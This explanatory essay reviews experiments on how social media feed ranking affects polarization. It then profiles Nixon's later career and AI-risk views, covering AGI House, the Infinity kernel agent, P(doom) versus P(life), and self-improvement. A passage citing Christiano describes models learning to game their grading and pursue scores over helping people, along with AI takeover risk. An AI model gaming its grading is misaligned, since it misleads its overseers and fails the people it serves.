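Researchers now have much better evidence on what feeds do than Shah had when he objected, though most of it concerns politics. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order. The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers vary), and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24 SD.

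Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 SD less than those in the chronological feed. The 2019 post had described this gap between engagement and stated preference. Across all tweets, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 SD, so the fault seems limited to how the system handles politics.

Milli and her co-authors then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, using the ten tweets each person rated highest out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The pool of tweets was small and nobody used the simulated feed, but the result gives some support to Shah's worry that people would ask for material that flatters their politics.

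Changing what people see for several days is a stronger test. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on polarization from chronological feeds or from showing fewer posts by like-minded sources. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, focused on the content of posts instead. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in summer 2024 and installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes and flagged any post with at least four.

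After three days of ordinary use, the extension spent seven days moving flagged posts down for some participants and adding more of them for others. Those who saw fewer rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 0-to-100 scale than a control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Seeing fewer flagged posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but the effect on emotions had gone by the final survey. The study, which *Science* published in November 2025, shows that ranking can affect attitudes, but not how long the change lasts. The confidence interval for the warmer ratings also includes effects close to zero.

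A longer trial grew out of an open competition. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, offered $60,000 in prizes and estimated that testing each winner would cost about $50,000. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the results in a paper of the same title. Over six months around the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two promoted posts with constructive qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources of varied politics. The remaining two added political posts that both parties might value or that contradicted stereotypes of the parties.

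| Outcome, all five alternatives combined | Change against normal feeds |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 SD |
| Gap in warmth between own and other party | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Reported experience on the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
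| Wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy across parties | no significant effect |

Only two of the five alternatives significantly reduced polarization on their own. Added news reduced it by 0.044 SD, and constructive ranking with less toxicity reduced it by 0.042 SD. Since hostility between American parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year, Stray and his co-authors equate the 1.5 points with two and a half years of that growth. The comparison makes a very small effect sound large. They have reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform made such a change for everyone, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what other people chose to post. However, only 3,739 participants completed the final survey.

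The wellbeing result matters most for the 2019 estimates. Vendrov and Nixon's estimate of a million QALYs depends on better feeds making people feel better, and six months of altered feeds produced no detectable gain. This doesn't refute the estimate, because most of the altered feeds aimed to reduce polarization and a 1% gain during use could be too small to detect. Still, people reported slightly worse experiences on feeds that made them slightly less hostile. The 2019 definition of alignment, which is based only on users' values, offers no clear way to weigh that tradeoff.

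The effects on time spent matter for the economic model because companies are more likely to adopt a better feed if it costs them little. Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. He speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that participants found the alternatives a relief. Stray's team does not know why X differed.

### Who controls the feed

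In all of these experiments, researchers decided what a better feed was, and about three quarters of Piccardi's participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Vendrov and Nixon had wanted users to describe their goals in plain language and have the feed adjust. A project called GreenEarth goes part of the way towards this. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, several members of the challenge's team are building open-source recommender software for Bluesky so that users can choose or even create their own feeds. Bluesky is a social network whose open protocol lets outsiders supply feeds.

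Picking a ready-made feed takes much less effort than adjusting settings, which almost nobody did in 2019. It also removes the need to persuade a large company to change its ranking for everyone. In the economic model, companies would make that change once the evidence was good enough. But a feed that people must choose will reach only those who look for it, and the 100 million user-years in the 2019 estimate came from people who mostly accept whatever appears first.

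## AGI House, Infinity and Nixon's later views on AI risk

By 2024, when researchers ran the largest of these trials, Nixon had moved on to other work. In 2021 he started Omniscience, a company that uses AI to generate whole books. Late that year he and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, leased an eight-bedroom mansion in Hillsborough, a wealthy suburb south of San Francisco. Emerson, Cai and Baker-White described the house in Forbes in May 2024. Nixon and Karpathy called it NeoGenesis and used it for parties and hackathons, events where people build software in a day or so. Nixon told Manifold that he had first imagined a five-day course modeled on Navy SEAL training, in which people would write every standard machine learning algorithm from scratch, including every kind of recommender system.

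Neighbors complained about noise and parking. Soon after ChatGPT made AGI a news topic, Nixon renamed the place AGI House. In February 2023 he transferred the lease to Rocky Yu, a startup founder who had moved in two months earlier. In August he leased another mansion, in San Francisco's Twin Peaks neighborhood, and gave it the same name.

Nixon says he founded both houses and brought Yu in to manage operations. Yu says he always expected to take over, that Nixon exaggerates his role, and that he told Nixon to feel free to start a new house but not to use the name.

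Yu applied for the trademark in January 2024, and Nixon applied a month later. According to trademarkregistration.app's *AGI HOUSE*, Yu's company won a registration that November, but only on the Supplemental Register, which is for names that are not yet distinctive enough for full protection. This kind of registration doesn't carry the usual legal presumption of ownership, and a proceeding to cancel it opened in March 2025. Yu's company later sued Nixon for infringement, and Nixon filed his own federal complaint on December 17, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *‘AGI House’ AI Event Trademark Fight Expands With Countersuit* (2025), Nixon alleges that he hired Yu as house manager and that Yu secretly took the brand. Daily Journal's *Entrepreneur says manager stole AI mansion, denying he abandoned it* (2025) reports Yu's version, which is that Nixon abandoned the project and wanted to return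 once it had succeeded.

The trademark record dates the company's first use of the name to February 2023, after Nixon had renamed the house. That supports his claim to have chosen the name, but he could still have given up his rights to it when he left. In 2026 both men were still using it.

In September 2023 the San Francisco house hosted a gathering of effective accelerationists (e/acc), who want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Hosting it is weak evidence of what Nixon believes, since the house holds many kinds of events and he says he doesn't take sides. He does defend e/acc on one point, arguing that it is largely a reaction to decades of slow progress in American technology and manufacturing, although effective altruists tend to see it as a reaction against them.

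### Infinity and Ignition

Nixon founded his current company, Infinity, in August 2025, according to Barchart's *Infinity’s Agentic Tools Get AI Chips Inference-Ready in Days*, a republished company announcement. Infinity makes an AI agent called Ignition, which writes the software that new chips need to run AI models. Much of this software consists of kernels, small programs that each perform one mathematical operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a particular chip. Nvidia has spent about two decades building its own software, CUDA. Rival chips can be just as powerful and still fail to sell because nobody has written equivalent software for them.

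Ignition writes a kernel, tests it, measures its speed and rewrites it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Infinity raises $15M to run AI inference on any chipset* (2026), engineers decide which tools Ignition should build, and the agent builds them. Other programs check that the results are correct to the last bit. On a chip from d-Matrix, Ignition reached up to 92% of the theoretical peak speed within 10 hours. On an Nvidia chip, a day of automated work made one language model run 34% faster than with vLLM, a widely used program for running such models. In July 2026 Infinity raised $15 million at a valuation of $100 million. It generally charges customers about a fifth of what they save on extra computing.

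Infinity calls Ignition "recursively self-improving". AI safety researchers usually reserve that phrase for an AI that makes itself more intelligent, and so better at improving itself further. Infinity uses it to mean that Ignition records what worked, turns it into tools and uses them on the next job. Later jobs become easier, but the language model behind the agent need not become smarter.

Nixon's ambitions go well beyond kernels. He told Manifold that, ideally, most scientific and technological progress would come through Infinity within five years. His method is to find a measure of success for each problem and have agents optimize it. The measure might be an airplane's speed in a simulation, or how tightly a cancer drug's antibody binds to a patient's tumor, within limits on toxicity. The method suits kernels because a program can time them and check their output exactly. Binding is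 a less direct measure of the recovery a patient wants. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon had warned about heavily optimizing this kind of imperfect measure.

### The claim that AGI already exists

The interview, which Manifold published on February 12, 2026, is the fullest account of Nixon's later views. When Hsu remarked that Infinity's plans came close to AI improving itself, Nixon replied that people are in far more danger of dying from cancers that go uncured because others are too afraid of AI.

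Nixon is less afraid partly because he thinks AGI has already arrived. He takes the word "general" literally. A neural network of the 2010s learned one task, and each new task required new data and more training. A foundation model, trained on vast amounts of text, can attempt almost anything that someone describes to it. By this definition, he dates AGI to June 2022, when he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude. By his count, the world had therefore lived with AGI for three and a half years without disaster. He suspects that people who fear AGI use the word for whatever would kill everybody, so they will always redefine it to exclude the systems that exist.

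Nixon has a point about false alarms, since many people feared the release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and it proved harmless. But relabeling today's systems doesn't change what stronger ones could do. Hsu made this objection in the interview, saying that the people Nixon disagrees with are worried about AI that improves itself, far surpasses humans and acts on its own goals. A few safe years with weaker systems are poor evidence that such an AI would be safe.

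Nixon also concludes that AI companies are competing daily for customers rather than racing to AGI. He thinks it almost inconceivable that one company could reach some threshold and stay ahead forever. If a lab pulls ahead with a better coding tool, its rivals shift money to coding tools and hire away the people who know how that one works. He said the leading models had been closely matched for about three years and that several Chinese companies had joined the leading group.

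This is a good argument against a permanent monopoly as long as engineers who can change jobs have the crucial knowledge. It becomes weaker if AI systems do the research, which is Infinity's goal, because a rival can't hire those systems away. Close competition also doesn't protect against accidents, since a lab that is barely ahead has more to lose by stopping to test its models.

### What "alignment" used to mean

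Nixon makes a similar complaint about the word "alignment". As he remembers it, the alignment problem was how to keep an AI system true to human interests while it repeatedly transformed itself without human feedback. People now use the word for training chatbots on human ratings, and sometimes for what he regards as censorship. He is right that these are different problems and that progress on one may not help with another. But his own 2019 post contributed to this shift in usage by applying the word to news feeds. The original problem also remains, and Nixon himself allows that it might be "vaguely relevant" to projects that attempt recursive self-improvement.

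Nixon's more substantial argument is that the early fears came from an older kind of AI, which searched for extreme solutions to a literally stated goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread these fears, imagined an AI told to pick up a strawberry that would destroy the world to make certain it had succeeded. In another well-known example, an AI that runs a factory turns the universe into paperclips. Nixon argues that Yudkowsky never updated his ideas for machine learning, and that a current model could run a paperclip factory without doing anything like this.

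Language models understand ordinary requests much better than these stories assumed, but some worries about AI come from machine learning itself. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). According to the same article, the concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model could understand exactly what its users want and still pursue the score.

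### Pascal's mugging

People who worry about AI often state a P(doom), their probability that it will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Nixon considers P(doom) inherently a case of Pascal's mugging. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God. In the modern version, an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a vast number of lives in return. The man is almost sure this is a lie, but if he multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, the mugger can always win by promising more. A one in 10 trillion chance of saving 100 trillion lives is worth ten lives on average, so by this reasoning the man should hand over his wallet.

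Nixon sees the same trick in the argument that a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction should take over a person's life. He also cites the finding by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people give too much weight to small probabilities. He says people worry about something once it seems possible, and can't feel the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in 10 trillion.

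However, that difference matters a great deal. With about 8 billion people alive, a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone amounts to 8 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Governments and engineers routinely act on smaller risks. Many researchers, including Christiano, also think the risk is much larger, and Nixon accepts that intense concern is rational if catastrophe has a substantial probability. His objection works better against one version of longtermism, the view that people's moral priority should be the far future. In this version, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs any good done today, because trillions of people might live later. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% can ignore that argument and still have good reason to work on AI safety.

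### Maximizing "P(life)"

Nixon would replace P(doom) with P(life), the chance that people now alive will survive. An AI catastrophe lowers it, and cures for cancer or aging raise it. He puts it at 10 to 15% for someone his age.

The number is low mainly because he expects people to die of ordinary diseases. He thinks AI could help prevent many of these deaths, but he expects a popular movement to obstruct it, as he thinks environmentalists obstructed nuclear power and bioethicists obstructed stem cell research. He believes only competition with China keeps both the American left and right from turning against AI. He also expects institutions to resist automation. Around 2020, he dealt with government offices where a caller waited about 40 minutes for a clerk to change a database entry that a website could have handled.

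Disease is certainly the likelier killer if nothing changes. But a simplified calculation shows how much P(life) favors speed. Let $d$ be the chance of an AI catastrophe, and $s$ the chance that, if there is none, medicine advances in time to save people now alive. Then

$$P(\text{life}) = (1 - d)\,s.$$

Nixon calls the chance of doom low but gives no figure. The numbers below are invented, except for the first P(life), which is the middle of his range.

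| | Catastrophe ($d$) | Medicine arrives in time ($s$) | P(life) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development | 5% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Faster development | 10% | 15.0% | 13.5% |

Faster development scores better on P(life) even though it doubles the chance that everyone dies. P(life) counts the death of a child in a catastrophe next year and the death of a person from old age in 2080 as equal losses, and it gives no weight to later generations. Nixon recommends it as a way to care about extinction to an appropriate degree. He objects to a morality that would sacrifice living people for trillions who might exist in the future, but one can reject that morality and still give future people some weight.

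His view of regulation is similar. He opposed the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Nixon calls this limit unreasonable because, he says, models of that size are quite safe. But the threshold determined which developers had to write and follow safety plans, and did not cap the size of models. Requiring such plans can be reasonable even if a model turns out to be safe.

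The bill addressed harms including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Nixon praises research on these dangers because researchers can test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A stronger objection to the threshold is that computing power is a crude guide to danger, since better methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power.

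### How fast AI can improve itself

Nixon's low estimate of doom depends most on his doubts about the technology. He told Emerson and colleagues that he had once worried that superintelligence might not be controllable. His research on uncertainty reduced that worry. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, and quality superintelligence, which thinks better than any human. Nixon believes AI already has speed superintelligence, though unevenly, and will remain limited in quality superintelligence. He said language models improve for a while and then approach a ceiling. He likes to say that the "doomers" are the real dreamers, because they believe the technology can do anything.

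Two reports published after the interview are evidence against the ceiling. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the largely software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, models completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By the time of METR's report, the best public models had the same success rate on tasks of up to 27 hours, in a new and harder set with checkable answers. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up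 from less than 1% in February, when Manifold published the interview.

Nixon's case depends on progress slowing down, and over those months it did not. Still, neither figure proves that AI will improve itself out of control, since research could become harder as fast as the AI doing it gets better, and people still supervised the work at Anthropic. The figures are less of a problem for his pessimism about medicine, because a laboratory can make rapid progress while hospitals and regulators do not.

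His own statements have also changed. When he announced Infinity's funding on X in July 2026, he praised AI systems that "enable, optimize and invent" the next generation of AI systems, according to The Next Web's *This startup raised $15M to break Nvidia’s tightest grip on AI*. In August, Barchart quoted him as crediting recursive self-improvement with "a scientific breakthrough". If he meant the phrase in its strong sense, he had abandoned the doubt his low estimate rests on. He may have meant only that Ignition reuses its tools, but then his company was stretching the term, much as he accuses others of doing with "alignment".

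Nixon's hopes for AI are also hard to reconcile with his doubts. He wants AI to reverse aging within the lifetime of people now alive, which would probably take research well beyond anything humans have managed. An AI that capable might also be able to do great harm. Nixon could reply that a fast but otherwise ordinary AI scientist would be enough, but then speed alone would be very powerful, and a limit on the quality of its thinking would be less reassuring.

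### Whether he broke with effective altruism

Nixon often sounds like an opponent of effective altruism. He argues that people in the movement wanted to save the world and went looking for an apocalypse to prevent, and that for many former Christians, AI risk takes the place of religion. He is equally skeptical of warnings from the heads of AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both exist because their founders thought a rival was too careless, so an executive who seems careless can lose staff to a competitor.

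These explanations may be true of some people, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Similar explanations apply to Nixon. He says his own circle has a "creator complex" instead of a savior complex, and he runs a company that benefits from rapid progress in AI.

Yet he also says he more or less identifies as an early effective altruist. He believes the most altruistic thing anyone can do is save everyone's life with superintelligence, and that this is obvious if the probability of doom is low. Nixon says that if Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares shared his estimate of that probability, they would be doing roughly what he does. He still looks for the action that does the most good, but he now considers the risk small and gives priority to people already alive.

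The 2019 post also judged causes by how neglected they were, so a low risk of doom would not be enough to make Infinity a good cause by its standards. Infinity has commercial investors and, as The Next Web notes, many competitors trying to reduce Nvidia's dominance in AI software. Without Infinity, other companies would probably produce much of the same software. Cheaper computing also helps every use of AI, including advertising and the feeds that Nixon once wanted to fix. To justify Infinity on altruistic grounds, he would need to show that it makes cures arrive sooner than they would if its competitors did the work without it.
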